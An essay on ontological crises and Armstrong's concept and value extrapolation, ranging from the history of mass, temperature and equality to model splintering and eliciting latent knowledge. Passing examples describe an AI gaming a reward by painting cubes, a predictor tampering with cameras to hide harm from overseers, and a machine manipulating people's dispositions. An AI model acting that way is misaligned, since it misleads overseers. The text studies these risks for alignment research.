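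Dai asked what *m* could be, since it would have to accept any possible state of the world. The robot's *m* is the camera and the software that turns a view of the living room into a list of objects. This works for a coin on the carpet, but if the robot is switched off there is no list, and so no value. A photograph of a coin that fools the software counts as a coin, which is the webcam problem again. The designers could instead use the list that the robot would make after a close look in good light. It's easy enough to say what a good look is for coins, but not for pain in an unfamiliar kind of mind.

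The reader answered that as people learn more, they can describe in more detail how their judgements depend on the world, and that this is what happened with past discoveries in physics. On this view, the feeling of crisis comes later, when people see how their judgements work, dislike something about them, and don't know how to improve them. That seems a fair description of the argument over chimpanzees, where everyone has a first reaction and the dispute is over whether to trust it. The proposal gives an agent a starting point, provided it already has a perceptual system worth trusting.

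### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule that if something we value turns out to be made of parts, we should value the parts in that arrangement as we valued the whole. Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the outside world to be warm, just as we want our friends to be happy, not just seem happy. Then their scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When these people picture tiny balls bouncing, they feel no warmth, and some despair, thinking there is no real heat in the universe.

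Yudkowsky replies that their despair rests on the value judgement that only basic things are worth having. That judgement doesn't follow from the physical finding that heat isn't basic. The despairing people could stop caring about warmth or transfer their feelings to the motion of particles. Either would leave them with consistent values, so they can't choose between the two on grounds of consistency. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing.

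This will persuade many people, but it is advice for someone who is still confused. The atomic diamond machine isn't confused and would have no reason to accept the advice, so its designers would have to build the rule in from the start.

The rule also has to say what to rescue. Suppose that these people had believed, as many scientists did around 1800, that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had come to think that the fluid was what mattered. When the theory fails, they could look for whatever most resembles caloric. Yudkowsky suggests electricity, which is absurd as an object of their affection for warm baths. The better course is to go back to what they felt before they had the theory, and attach that to the motion of particles. (Philosophers of science have asked whether "caloric" partly referred to something real all along.)

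Going back in this way can discard too much. The Christian belief that God created souls equal helped produce the movement against slavery, so someone who removed every moral conviction with a factual mistake in its history might lose the conviction that all people have rights. Yudkowsky considers three options without choosing between them: keeping explicit moral theories wherever they don't need much stretching, being sceptical of those that came from fragile reasoning, and keeping only the feelings that preceded any theory. One suggestion is to let a single person look at each method's results and reject the method if they are horrifying. The article also gives the obvious objection that ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future that thought little of a glorious death in battle.

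### When the nearest counterpart is a bad one

Looking for the nearest counterpart can also go wrong when the old concept depended on something that the new theory removes. The blog essay *Ontological Crises* describes a hypothetical AI programmed to care only about people who exist now. Its programmer assumed Newton's physics, in which "now" means the same everywhere, and died without leaving anyone else the power to change the AI's ethics. People have begun to settle other galaxies, and according to relativity, observers who move differently disagree about which distant events are happening now.

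The nearest counterpart to the programmer's "now" is the present as measured by a clock moving with the AI. But two copies of the AI moving at different speeds could then disagree by centuries about when a distant person starts to matter, while agreeing on every fact. The Earth's rotation alone could make a person in the Andromeda galaxy start to matter in the morning and stop mattering by evening. The shift in "now" is roughly the distance in light years multiplied by the observer's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The equator moves at about 0.46 km per second and Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so the shift there is up to about four years in each direction every day.

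The essay considers several alternatives, none of them clearly right. The AI could adopt one standard clock for the whole universe, but the choice of clock looks arbitrary. It could care only about people whose births it could in principle have observed by now, or about everyone whose birth it can no longer affect, but neither seems to be what the programmer wanted. It could also give up the rule and ask what the programmer would have wanted instead. The author would prefer this if the programmer would also have given up the rule, but stipulates that the programmer would not have.

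The diamond machine would have less trouble with relativity because its measure of time, unlike the programmer's "now", has a suitable replacement. All observers agree on the time measured by a clock moving with each atom, and for slow atoms it hardly differs from the old kind of time.

### When the valued thing does not exist

The cases so far mostly concern things that exist but aren't fundamental. Another of Dai's readers thought it much harder to deal with something that doesn't exist, like the sister in Pärnpuu's example.

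Free will may be such a thing. Many people's sense of moral responsibility seems to require choices that physical causes don't determine. On learning that people are physical systems, some deny it, some redefine free will to fit physics, and others conclude that it doesn't exist. As with pain, people in the last two groups may agree on all the facts about the brain. Arbital recommends asking what you would have thought if you had grown up knowing the physics and nobody had told you to be upset about it. This may help with the distress, but it doesn't settle the question, because two children could learn the same physics in societies with different practices and each find their own society's practice obvious. One society's courts might punish wrongdoers because they deserve it, while the other's only detain people to prevent further harm.

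Loss of faith in God is the standard example of an ontological crisis, and LessWrong's entry on the topic calls it a clear one. Dai doubted that it was a severe crisis, or a crisis at all. A world of gods, self, other people and dumb matter differs little from the same world without gods, so a utility function written for the first would still work in the second. Both are much further from a world of particles.

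Dai is right about the size of the change to the ontology, but the effect on the goal can be much larger. Suppose a believer gives avoiding God's displeasure absolute priority. Almost any choice might affect it slightly, so the believer's other preferences hardly ever matter. Once the believer loses faith, every choice depends on those untested preferences. The effect on a person is usually milder, because people tend to have several reasons for what they do. Pärnpuu imagines a Christian who loses her faith and goes on helping the poor out of concern for the common good. A machine with a single explicit goal has no other reasons or earlier feelings to fall back on, so its designers would have to tell it to return to what they intended.

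### Might there be no translation?

Dai complained that nihilism, here the view that our values have no valid translation into a true model of the world, gets too little attention. Evolution is not a farsighted or benevolent designer, so perhaps we can do no better than the robot that crashed. Many people dislike arbitrary moral rules and would accept only a translation based on some principle. But our everyday models are a jumble that evolution put together, and there may be no principled way to translate a jumble. (Dai also hoped that one general method might solve many such problems at once.)

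A reader replied that the problem has too many solutions, not too few. If we require only that the robot still collect change in an ordinary house, a huge number of translations would work. We can add further requirements and still have candidates left, unless we insist that only one translation be possible.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects the assumption, which Dai shares, that a rational agent's utility function must apply to complete physical states of the universe. An agent can instead assign values to statements such as "this is a carbon atom in a diamond". The value of a statement must equal the average of the values of the more specific statements it covers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent gives a carbon atom in a diamond a value of 1, then learns that 99% of such atoms are carbon-12 and 1% are carbon-13. It could value both kinds at 1, or it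 could value carbon-12 at about 1.01 and carbon-13 at 0. Both options give an average of 1, so the agent's earlier values don't determine which to choose.

The reader's reply therefore refutes the claim that no translation works, but it doesn't answer Dai's worry about arbitrariness, because a choice among equally good translations is arbitrary. For the robot this hardly matters, since any sensible translation will send it after the same coins. But in the election, one translation gives the voter a single vote and another gives her 1,001. Dai conceded that one could call it premature to despair over such cases, since nobody has shown that they are unsolvable.

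## Mass, temperature and equality: how people have carried concepts into new theories

People have replaced their theories many times, usually keeping some of the old words. Physicists still speak of mass, and Americans still quote "all men are created equal", although both have changed their minds about what the words cover. So history contains real answers to the sort of question that Dai's robot and the diamond machine face. These answers are imperfect evidence, because we use the modern concepts to judge how well people extended the old ones.

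### Two heirs of Newton's mass

In Newton's physics, a body's mass is a single number that plays several roles. Multiplying it by the body's velocity gives the body's momentum, and it stays the same however fast the body moves. No quantity in Einstein's special relativity plays both roles. Rest mass, *m*, is the mass that someone moving along with the body would measure. Relativistic mass, *M*, grows with the body's speed *v*:

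*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Momentum in relativity equals *Mv*, so "momentum is mass times velocity" is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass. "A body's mass does not depend on its speed" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that nothing settles whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. On this view, the word partially referred to both. A Newtonian sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise has no definite truth value. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a relatively modest claim, because other philosophers have argued that reference is never determinate.

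Some of Newton's sentences, such as the law that force equals mass times acceleration, are false whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. It resists a sideways push like a Newtonian body of 1.25 kg, but it resists a push from behind like one of about 1.95 kg. The physicist Matt Strassler points out that no definition of relativistic mass is consistent with all of Newton's laws.

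Suppose an engineer in 1850 had ordered a machine to speed up a probe while keeping its mass at exactly 1 kg. At 30 km per second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the probe's rest mass and relativistic mass differ by five parts in a billion, so nothing in the engineer's experience could have shown which one the order referred to. At 60% of the speed of light, the machine would have to discard a fifth of the probe if the order meant relativistic mass, but nothing if it meant rest mass.

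Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that scientific definitions are always somewhat imprecise but that this usually does no harm, so scientists need to refine a term only in the special cases where the imprecision leaves its reference unsettled. This is sensible advice for people who notice when they have reached such a case, but the machine might pass the speed at which the two readings start to matter without noticing.

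Physicists did refine the term "mass", and most now use it for rest mass, but relativistic mass still has defenders. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov starts from the idea that mass measures a body's resistance to acceleration. This resistance grows as the body approaches the speed of light, so Petkov concludes that its mass grows too. The two sides disagree about which part of the old concept to keep, and no experiment can decide between them because they use the same equations and predict the same measurements.

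On AXRP, the interviewer asked Armstrong whether there had been many ways to extend concepts like energy and inertial mass into relativity. Armstrong said not really, and that physical concepts tend to have one clear successor, but added that this might be an illusion because people may have discarded other successors along the way. People did discard other successors to the concept of mass.

### Temperature as measured and as felt

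Armstrong thinks that temperature has two successor concepts, both still in use. The physical one is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, or roughly how much energy a system must absorb to raise its entropy by one unit. The other is the feeling of hot or cold, which neuroscience now studies. The two can differ in everyday life. A metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it when a thermometer gives the same reading for both, and people often shiver while a fever is rising. A machine told to keep a patient warm would have to decide which of the two to control.

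Perhaps both meanings survived because different people needed them. Engineers and nurses can each use the word their own way without much confusion, whereas the two kinds of mass were candidates for the same place in the same equations.

Even within physics, there is more than one way to define temperature. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, notes that the definition in terms of average energy of motion, which de Blanc's thermostat used, holds only in special cases and cannot apply to heat radiation. The entropy definition covers radiation, but it gives negative temperatures to a few unusual systems. These systems are hotter than anything with a positive temperature, in the sense that heat flows from them into it. An agent that wanted the highest possible temperature would have to decide whether that meant the largest number or the greatest tendency to give off heat.

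### Did the old word already have an answer?

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, denied that either relativistic quantity was what Newton had been talking about. He called the two theories incommensurable, meaning that no single language can express both in full. The term comes from geometry, where it describes lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square.

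Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, traces this to the way students learn scientific words. They learn "mass" from examples rather than from a definition, and they learn it together with "force" and some of the laws that connect the two. Kuhn imagines that there are only two ways to do this. Some students learn mass through Newton's second law, as the force on a body divided by its acceleration, and discover the law of gravity later by observation. Others learn mass through the law of gravity and discover the second law later. The two groups agree about the mass of everything they meet.

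Then astronomers find that the Moon's orbit doesn't fit the theory. The first group can change the law of gravity, but it can't change the second law without changing what it means by "mass". The second group has the opposite problem. If both laws have to change, as they did with Einstein, both groups need a new vocabulary.

If Kuhn is right, two designers could agree about every case so far and still want different things from a machine once Newton's laws fail. The machine also couldn't find an exact translation of a goal about Newtonian mass. Kuhn thought a historian could learn Newton's vocabulary like a foreign language, though, and a machine could presumably do the same. It could then predict what Newton would have said about bodies that obey his laws, but it has to act on bodies that don't. Kuhn compares rendering an old theory in new terms to translating literature, where responsible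 translators preserve different aspects of the original and none of them is simply right.

McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that Kuhn always meant incommensurability to affect only some groups of terms. On this reading, the other terms keep their meanings and give people enough common ground to compare the theories, and many critics were wrong to take Kuhn to mean that nothing carries over. So a goal stated in those terms might survive a scientific revolution intact. Physicists have also gone back to a concept of mass much like Newton's while keeping Einstein's theory. Vargas (2022), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto de "masa relativística"*, sees this as a problem for Kuhn because it fits poorly with the view that scientific change is holistic.

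Norton replies to Kuhn that a word can keep its reference through a change of theory if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to. If a bag of coins weighs 51 g and each coin weighs about 5 g, we conclude that the bag contains ten coins, because it can't contain 10.2. Similarly, Newton's and Einstein's theories give the Moon almost exactly the same mass, so Norton concludes that both are about the same property and that Newton was slightly wrong about it. This seems a good answer to Kuhn but a weaker one to Field, since relativity has two quantities that match Newton's mass at low speeds. Norton also concedes that people who doubt that science describes an independent reality will think the possible referents are much closer together, and he doesn't expect the two sides to settle the matter.

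Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's causal theory of reference would reassure a designer more. According to this theory, a word like "gold" refers to whatever is the same kind of stuff as the samples people first applied it to, even if all their beliefs about those samples were wrong. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which its inhabitants call "water", has a different chemical formula, XYZ. Putnam argued that their word and ours refer to different things, and already did in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart.

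If this is right, an order given in 1750 to collect gold was an order to collect the element with atomic number 79. A machine that later learned modern chemistry would carry out the order better than its owner could have. Kuhn agreed that the theory very nearly works for gold, but not for water. In 1750 chemists thought that being liquid was essential to water, whereas H₂O can also be ice or steam. Modern chemists can pick out the old substance as liquid H₂O, but then someone has to explain why those two properties matter and no others. Kuhn also asks whether heavy water, in which the hydrogen has an extra neutron, is really water, a question like the one carbon-14 raised for the diamond machine.

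Pointing at a sample is also ambiguous, as Norton observes. Someone who points at a cat and names it might be naming cats, furry things or four-legged things. Even when the reference is clear, it may not be what the speaker cares about. A traveller from Earth who asked for water while dying of thirst on Putnam's planet would gladly drink XYZ. A machine that refused to provide it because XYZ isn't water would be applying the word correctly but failing to give the traveller what they wanted.

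The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to expect such gaps almost everywhere. In *Verifiability* (1945), he imagined a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but then grew gigantic, and a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. We have no rule for these cases because we never needed one. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. We can make "tall" precise by choosing a height, but no list of tests for gold will cover every possible surprise. Kuhn makes a similar point about an animal that lays eggs and suckles its young. Zoologists could call it a mammal, but only by changing what it was to be a mammal.

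Because of open texture, no definition of a goal can settle every case in advance, however careful its author. Someone will have to decide the cases it leaves open, and it would be a mistake to describe those decisions as discoveries about what the author meant all along.

### From "all men are created equal" to votes for women

The Declaration of Independence called all men equal in 1776, and in 1920 a constitutional amendment barred American states from refusing anyone the vote because of their sex. This is one of Armstrong's favourite examples of successfully extending a concept. Armstrong admits that the amendment seems to contradict what the Declaration's writers wrote and intended, but thinks it followed fairly directly from the Declaration. Good evidence for this comes from Seneca Falls, where campaigners for women's rights issued their own version of the Declaration in 1848. It said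 that all men and women are created equal, and they used it to demand the vote.

John Adams, who served on the committee that drafted the original, had seen where such arguments might lead. In May 1776 he wrote a letter opposing any change to the rule that voters must own property. He warned that if men without property got the vote, women would demand it too, and so would boys between twelve and twenty-one. Women did later demand the vote, but Adams had offered his prediction as a reason to keep the property rule.

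A machine built in 1776 to promote equality as Adams understood it would therefore have opposed votes for women. One that followed the argument wherever it led might have gone on to give twelve-year-olds the vote, which few people today would count as progress. The extension that Armstrong calls successful lies between the two, and it is hard to say what rule would have made a machine stop there, other than one that already contained our present opinions.

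Armstrong thinks people could have extended the concept of equality in more than one way. People have many feelings about fairness, which depend on the situation and on how someone describes it. Legal equality captures some of these feelings and leaves out others, and it permits a great deal of inequality. If people discarded the idea of law and built something new from the same feelings, Armstrong thinks they might arrive at a different concept.

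According to Armstrong, human rights have been fairly easy to extend because a clear gap separates humans from other animals. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, it would be much harder to say who has these rights. In Norton's terms, the nearest alternatives happen to be missing. Armstrong suggests that people could draw the boundary generously, or could avoid creating beings that would blur it. The second policy keeps a concept usable by controlling what exists. That is reasonable when people are deciding whether to breed more intelligent chimpanzees, but it would be alarming if a machine controlled what exists to keep its own goals well defined.

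Compatible values can also come into conflict without any new theory. In the slides *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong mentions a Croatian communist who is a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could then be loyal to Croatia, the party and the federation, and seldom had to choose between them. By the end of 1991 the party had collapsed and Croatia had declared independence. Two people with identical opinions in 1985 could have ended up on opposite sides, and nothing they had said then would show that either had changed their values.

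### Judging with the concepts that won

In 1875 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that women were citizens but that citizenship did not include a right to vote. If someone had written a test of moral reasoning that year with the court's opinion as the answer key, a machine that supported votes for women would have failed. We would now say the key was wrong, but our own key has the same weakness, because we hold the values that won. The example shows that people can argue from an older principle to an extension we approve of, but not how often such arguments go wrong, since we would have to recognise the errors using the values those arguments produced.

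Philosophers of science have run into a version of this problem. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, discusses Philip Kitcher's theory of what past scientists were referring to. In this theory, certain of their beliefs fixed the reference of their terms. But we select those beliefs afterwards, knowing which ones turned out well, and the scientists didn't know that. This makes it easy to say that Newton really meant by "mass" the part of his concept that survived.

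According to a theorem in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011), if an old theory and its successor both succeed in some domain, then under certain conditions the old terms responsible for that success have counterparts in the new theory. Examples include classical mass and phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. The theorem is useful, but it does not fully remove the need for hindsight, because the counterparts are only guaranteed to match in the domain where the old theory worked. For mass, that domain is low speeds, where the engineer's machine already worked.

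The phlogiston example also suggests that people may drop a concept even if it has a counterpart in the new theory. Chemists dropped phlogiston, but physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", even after they learned to split atoms. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that there may be no true answer about whether some of our concepts still apply after a change of scientific ontology, and that it may depend partly on whether we happen to be disposed to keep using them. For example, Armstrong and the AXRP interviewer disagreed about the Greek elements, though not about the chemistry. Armstrong said that air and fire had no real modern extension, and the interviewer replied that people still talk about both and mostly agree on which stuff is air.

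A concept's survival may not be the right measure of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes how Feyerabend attacked the habit of favouring entrenched concepts over possible improvements. His complaint is fair for science, since chemists who wanted to explain burning lost nothing when they gave up phlogiston. Someone who values a thing for its own sake has more to lose if a machine discards the concept of that thing as outdated.

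In physics, a bad choice of concept can do only limited damage, because a theory built on it must still predict experimental measurements. Carlsmith points out that ethics has no such feedback. We can find out how moral opinions changed and where people came to agree, but these findings don't settle whether they were right to agree.

If Carlsmith is right about dispositions, a machine could look for the answer by studying people, though it would still have to decide which people to study. It could also change the answer by changing their dispositions. The suffragists changed people's dispositions too, and most of us think they did it fairly. So the machine would need to distinguish persuasion like theirs from manipulation, and Carlsmith expects "manipulation" to be one of the concepts that advanced AI systems will have to extend to new cases.

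## Armstrong's account of concept extrapolation

Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the stopping of the heart. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that has learned this definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons for causing their patients' deaths. The definition had worked because a stopped heart was accompanied by permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain, and the heart was the easiest of these to check. Once surgeons learned to restart hearts, a stopped heart no longer implied the other two, and people had to decide which of these features mattered. They mostly chose the state of the brain, and they will have to decide again if anyone learns to rebuild dead brains.

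Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, uses the term "model splintering" for the breakdown of features or concepts that worked in one world model when moving to another. If a value, goal or reward depends on those features, it breaks down too, and he calls this "value splintering". Concept extrapolation is the remedy for model splintering, and Armstrong calls it "value extrapolation" when the concept is a value. In his posts from 2026, he uses the term "value generalisation". An AI that only counts deaths needs concept extrapolation, while an AI whose goal is to prevent deaths needs value extrapolation.

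Franklin and colleagues think almost any concept can splinter, because outside mathematics our words stand for bundles of features that usually occur together. One of Armstrong's examples is honour, which has meant reputation, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity, among other things, though people in societies that prized it would probably have called it a single thing. If Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour, it wouldn't help to tell him to use our concepts instead, because ours will splinter too, as Armstrong expects happiness to.

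On AXRP, Armstrong placed all such changes on a continuum, from a repainted car, which is obviously still a car, to a new physics, where it may be quite unclear what to do. One reader of Armstrong's posts wanted to distinguish unfamiliar surroundings from revised models, because preventing trouble means watching the surroundings in the first case and limiting how the system revises itself in the second. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent should do once it is in trouble, where the two cases look much alike.

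### Comparing two models

Armstrong studies the step from one imperfect model to the next, rather than how far either is from a perfect one. AIXI shows why he focuses on the step, because it treats a move from classical to quantum hypotheses as a routine update, and nothing in its calculations marks the change as one that requires care.

*Technical model refinement formalism* (2020) defines a model as a triple, *M* = (*F*, *E*, *Q*). *F* is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. *E* is the set of situations the model covers, each a combination of feature values. *Q* is a probability distribution over those situations, so it gives the probability of some feature values given others. De Blanc's method needed models that move from state to state in equal time steps, but Armstrong's needs only that knowing some facts gives you information about others, so it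 can include the gas laws, which have no time steps.

Suppose that the agent adopts a new model, *M*\* = (*F*\*, *E*\*, *Q*\*). A map *q* takes situations in the new model to situations in the old one, often just by ignoring the new features. Every old situation must have at least one new counterpart, but *q* may leave out new situations that the old model never covered. The agent can then carry the new probabilities back to the old features. If *A* and *B* are sets of old situations, the carried-back probability of *A* given *B* is

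*Q*\*₀(*A* | *B*) = *Q*\*(*q*⁻¹(*A*) | *q*⁻¹(*B*)),

where *q*⁻¹(*A*) means all the new situations that *q* maps into *A*. If *Q*\*₀ is the same as *Q*, the change is a pure refinement, and the agent has only added detail. If they differ, the new model disagrees with the old one about something the old one covered. When the new model is the better of the two, the change is a correction.

The ideal gas law predicts that one mole of gas in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin has a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. If the agent switches to a model of bouncing atoms, all of one kind and of negligible size, averaging over the atoms gives 24.6 atmospheres again, so the switch is a pure refinement. The agent might then learn that the particles of a gas take up room and attract each other, by different amounts in different gases. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for this, gives about 24.3 atmospheres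 for nitrogen and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. If half of the vessels hold each gas, the carried-back distribution is an even split between 24.3 and 22.1. The old model gave 24.6 with certainty, so this second change is a correction.

### Red cubes and blue eggs

Whether a goal survives the change is a separate question. Armstrong borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which a machine sorts red, smooth, dark cubes from blue, furry, glowing, egg-shaped objects. The owner looks only at colour and rewards the machine for each red object. The machine observes all four features, so it has to restate the reward *R* in terms of them. Armstrong calls the restated reward, *R*\*, a refactoring, and requires only that it agree with the old one wherever the map applies: *R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)).

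Many rules pass this test. The last column below shows one of Armstrong's, which adds 1 if the object is a cube, ½ if it is smooth and ½ if it is dark, and subtracts 1 if it is red.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Average of the four features | Armstrong's odd rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, dark red cube (in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furry, glowing blue egg (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
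| Furry, dark red cube (new) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Smooth, dark blue cube (new) | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

The odd rule has colour backwards, but it scores every training object correctly. It even scores a red object correctly when the object is too far away for the machine to make out anything but its colour, because the machine can infer the other features from *Q*. But if the machine had a pot of blue paint, it could double its score by painting the cubes.

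Armstrong defines reward splintering as the case where there isn't exactly one natural refactoring. The definition is limited to natural refactorings because there will always be some rule like "count the red objects, except for the one that arrives next Tuesday", and if such rules were allowed, any change would splinter any goal. "Natural" means something like "simple", and Armstrong admits that the definition depends on several loose terms. Simplicity also depends on how the features are written, such as whether a model records the temperature or the departure from a standard temperature.

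The agent's route to the new model matters too. Suppose the machine first enters a wider world while still recording only colour, and later starts to record shape. "Count red" carries over without trouble at each step. But if the machine had gone directly from the training objects to the final model, it would have found two equally natural rules, because "count cubes" fits the training just as well. Since taking two steps can hide this ambiguity, Armstrong recommends that an agent always check for splintering against the original training cases.

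The choice of *q* can hide an ambiguity in the same way. Suppose all the training cubes contained palladium, and the machine later finds red cubes with vanadium inside. If *q* ignores the metal, it maps these to "red cube", and they automatically get full value. If *q* applies only to palladium cubes, the value of the vanadium cubes remains open. This is the carbon-14 problem again, and the formalism leaves it to whoever chooses *q* to resolve it.

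In *Generalised models as a category*, Armstrong rewrote the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations between them, though he expressed some doubt about the tool. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), by a category theorist, argues that nobody has yet worked out which transformations to allow. In Armstrong's strictest version, if each old situation pairs with exactly one new one, the two models must assign the same probability to both situations in a pair, so an agent couldn't change its mind about how common red cubes are. Armstrong also tried looser versions, but the critic thinks none of them captures the changes that matter. Until someone settles which transformations to allow, the formalism can describe a change of model but can't supply theorems about which ways of extending a goal are safe.

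### Choosing an extension

An agent that detects splintering could ask people what to do, and Armstrong suggests that splintering is a good signal of when to ask. But people can only help if they have a view. Anyone can tell a robot that turning a toy block upside down doesn't count as putting it on top of another block. People would find it much harder to say whether someone with no sense of identity could be happy, and Armstrong thinks that question has no answer until we choose one. On AXRP, Armstrong calls asking people a stopgap for systems much less capable than they are.

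The machine could idealise people's feedback instead, acting on what they would say under conditions they consider better. Or it could choose the simplest candidate, though this tends to favour rules about measurements. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, "make videos like these" fits its training perfectly. Armstrong believes that "make actual people happy" ranks close behind, well ahead of any rule about share prices or the moons of Jupiter, and that ruling out rules about measurements would therefore leave roughly what we want. He has not proved this, and he puts the chance that a formula could identify such rules without referring to values at 40%.

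People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may want not to want cigarettes. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes an earlier plan by Armstrong that gives meta-preferences priority. The machine collects many small preferences, each tied to the situation the person had in mind. It sorts them by level and combines them from the top down, adjusting its procedure after each level. It could instead extend ordinary preferences first and then fit them to the meta-preferences. Armstrong doesn't know which would work better.

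The remaining strategy is to act cautiously across several candidates. If the AI can't decide whether to value happy people (*R*₁) or videos of happy people (*R*₂), Armstrong suggests that it might maximise log *R*₁ + log *R*₂. Suppose that one unit of resources will make one person happy or produce a thousand videos. An AI that maximised the plain sum would make only videos. With logarithms, each further gain counts for less, and the best plan splits the resources evenly, however many videos a unit can produce. Half the resources would go on pointless videos, but the other half would make a great many people happy.

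However, the split depends on the list of candidates. If nine out of ten candidates are versions of the video goal, people get only a tenth of the resources. If the right extension isn't on the list, caution can't be expected to produce it. Armstrong thinks that producing good candidates may be harder than choosing among them, and the early experiments with captioned faces focused on producing them.

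Caution also fails when two candidates are opposites. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of wanting a high bank balance. This could extend to always wanting one, or to wanting one until the Bitcoin blockchain, a record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and wanting a low balance after that. Past that length, no plan is good by both standards. Armstrong replied that for every candidate that reverses a preference, another doubles it, so the odd ones tend to cancel out. (Strictly, it takes a tripling to offset a reversal.) Filan pointed out that if you average a value with its opposite, you value nothing.

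Armstrong then gave three reasons to consider reversals unlikely: a reversal makes a preference more complicated, the rest of our values don't reverse, and most people would say they didn't want theirs to. These reasons are sensible, and similar to those scientists have for expecting the laws of nature to hold tomorrow. But the last two are facts about human values, so the agent needs to know a fair amount about those values before it can extend them.

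### Is this skill necessary for alignment, and is it enough?

Between 2020 and 2023, Armstrong argued that an AI cannot be both powerful and aligned with human values unless it can extend those values to new situations. Some researchers hoped to solve an easier problem first and add human values later. Yudkowsky's version of the easier problem is to have a very powerful AI put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without killing everyone as a side effect.

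Armstrong thinks that even the strawberry task requires human values. Whatever a powerful AI does will affect the world, and we want it to avoid large or dangerous effects, but "large" and "dangerous" are not physical quantities. Suppose the AI finds that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone to restore the balance would be a trivial effect by comparison if measured by the mass displaced, but we would not want the AI to do it. To know which effects to avoid, the AI has to know what people care about, including in situations nobody has yet experienced.

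Several readers accepted that an AI needs some knowledge of values but doubted that it needs so much. A good personal assistant doesn't know everything an employer wants, so they describe the options and ask. Armstrong offered a harder case, in which the AI's actions will decide which of two new AI designs people deploy, and the consequences of both are unknown. One reader answered that the AI should explain this to people and let them choose. Another proposed that the AI do nothing whenever every option looks doubtful, and thought it could learn what people widely regard as acceptable by watching many videos.

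These replies reduce how much the AI has to extend concepts, but they don't eliminate the need. It would still have to extend "acceptable", and also "letting people choose" when it can predict how each phrasing of the question will affect the answer. Armstrong said on AXRP that the idea of an AI that accepts correction is itself an extension of a familiar one, the well-intentioned assistant. So concept extrapolation seems necessary, though it may be needed for only a few concepts.

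Armstrong also thinks the skill is nearly sufficient, given some basic information about human values. This is harder to accept, because it assumes the AI will act on the values it has extended.

A good extension may not exist. Armstrong's formalism is so general that one can easily invent cases where extension works and others where it is hopeless. The easy cases start with a simple true theory and treat the older concepts as approximations to it, which is roughly how physics turned out. Armstrong says human values are different, because they are not pieces of a single complete utility function and they contradict each other when people try to make them precise.

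Armstrong draws some comfort from there being no one true function that an AI must find, because several different extensions might all be good enough. For example, most people have never decided how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. Their answers would vary enormously, but hardly any would lead to a world without people or without art. This is a fair point about trade-offs between good things, but it doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an embryo has human rights, where Armstrong notes that some of the biggest fights occur.

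### One more correct label

The idea that a machine could keep extending a concept by itself leads to a puzzle from work on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a program that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen while something terrible happens. The program's internal calculations may contain the truth, and the problem is how to extract it. ARC, the research centre that published the report, describes the main difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

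*Implications of automated ontology identification* supposes that someone has found an automatic method for ontology identification. The user asks a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and people label a set of easy cases in which they can't go wrong. The method then finds a reporter, a simple program that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers yes or no. The reporter must be conservative, meaning it never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. It must also be helpful, meaning it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. Without the first requirement, random answers would do, and without the second, the reporter could memorise the labels and answer no to everything else.

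Suppose the true answer is yes in 400 of 1,000 cases, and people have labelled 50 of those 400. The first reporter answers yes in at least one further case. Because it is conservative, that answer must be correct, so the user can add the case to the labelled set as though a person had checked it. The user then repeats the process with the larger set, training a new predictor if necessary. The combined system answers yes whenever any of its reporters does, and since none of them ever wrongly answers yes, the combined system doesn't either. As long as the user can always find a predictor with suitable internal calculations, the system will answer yes in all 400 cases after at most 350 rounds. Its default answer of no is correct for the other 600, so the user has a perfect oracle even though people labelled only the easy cases.

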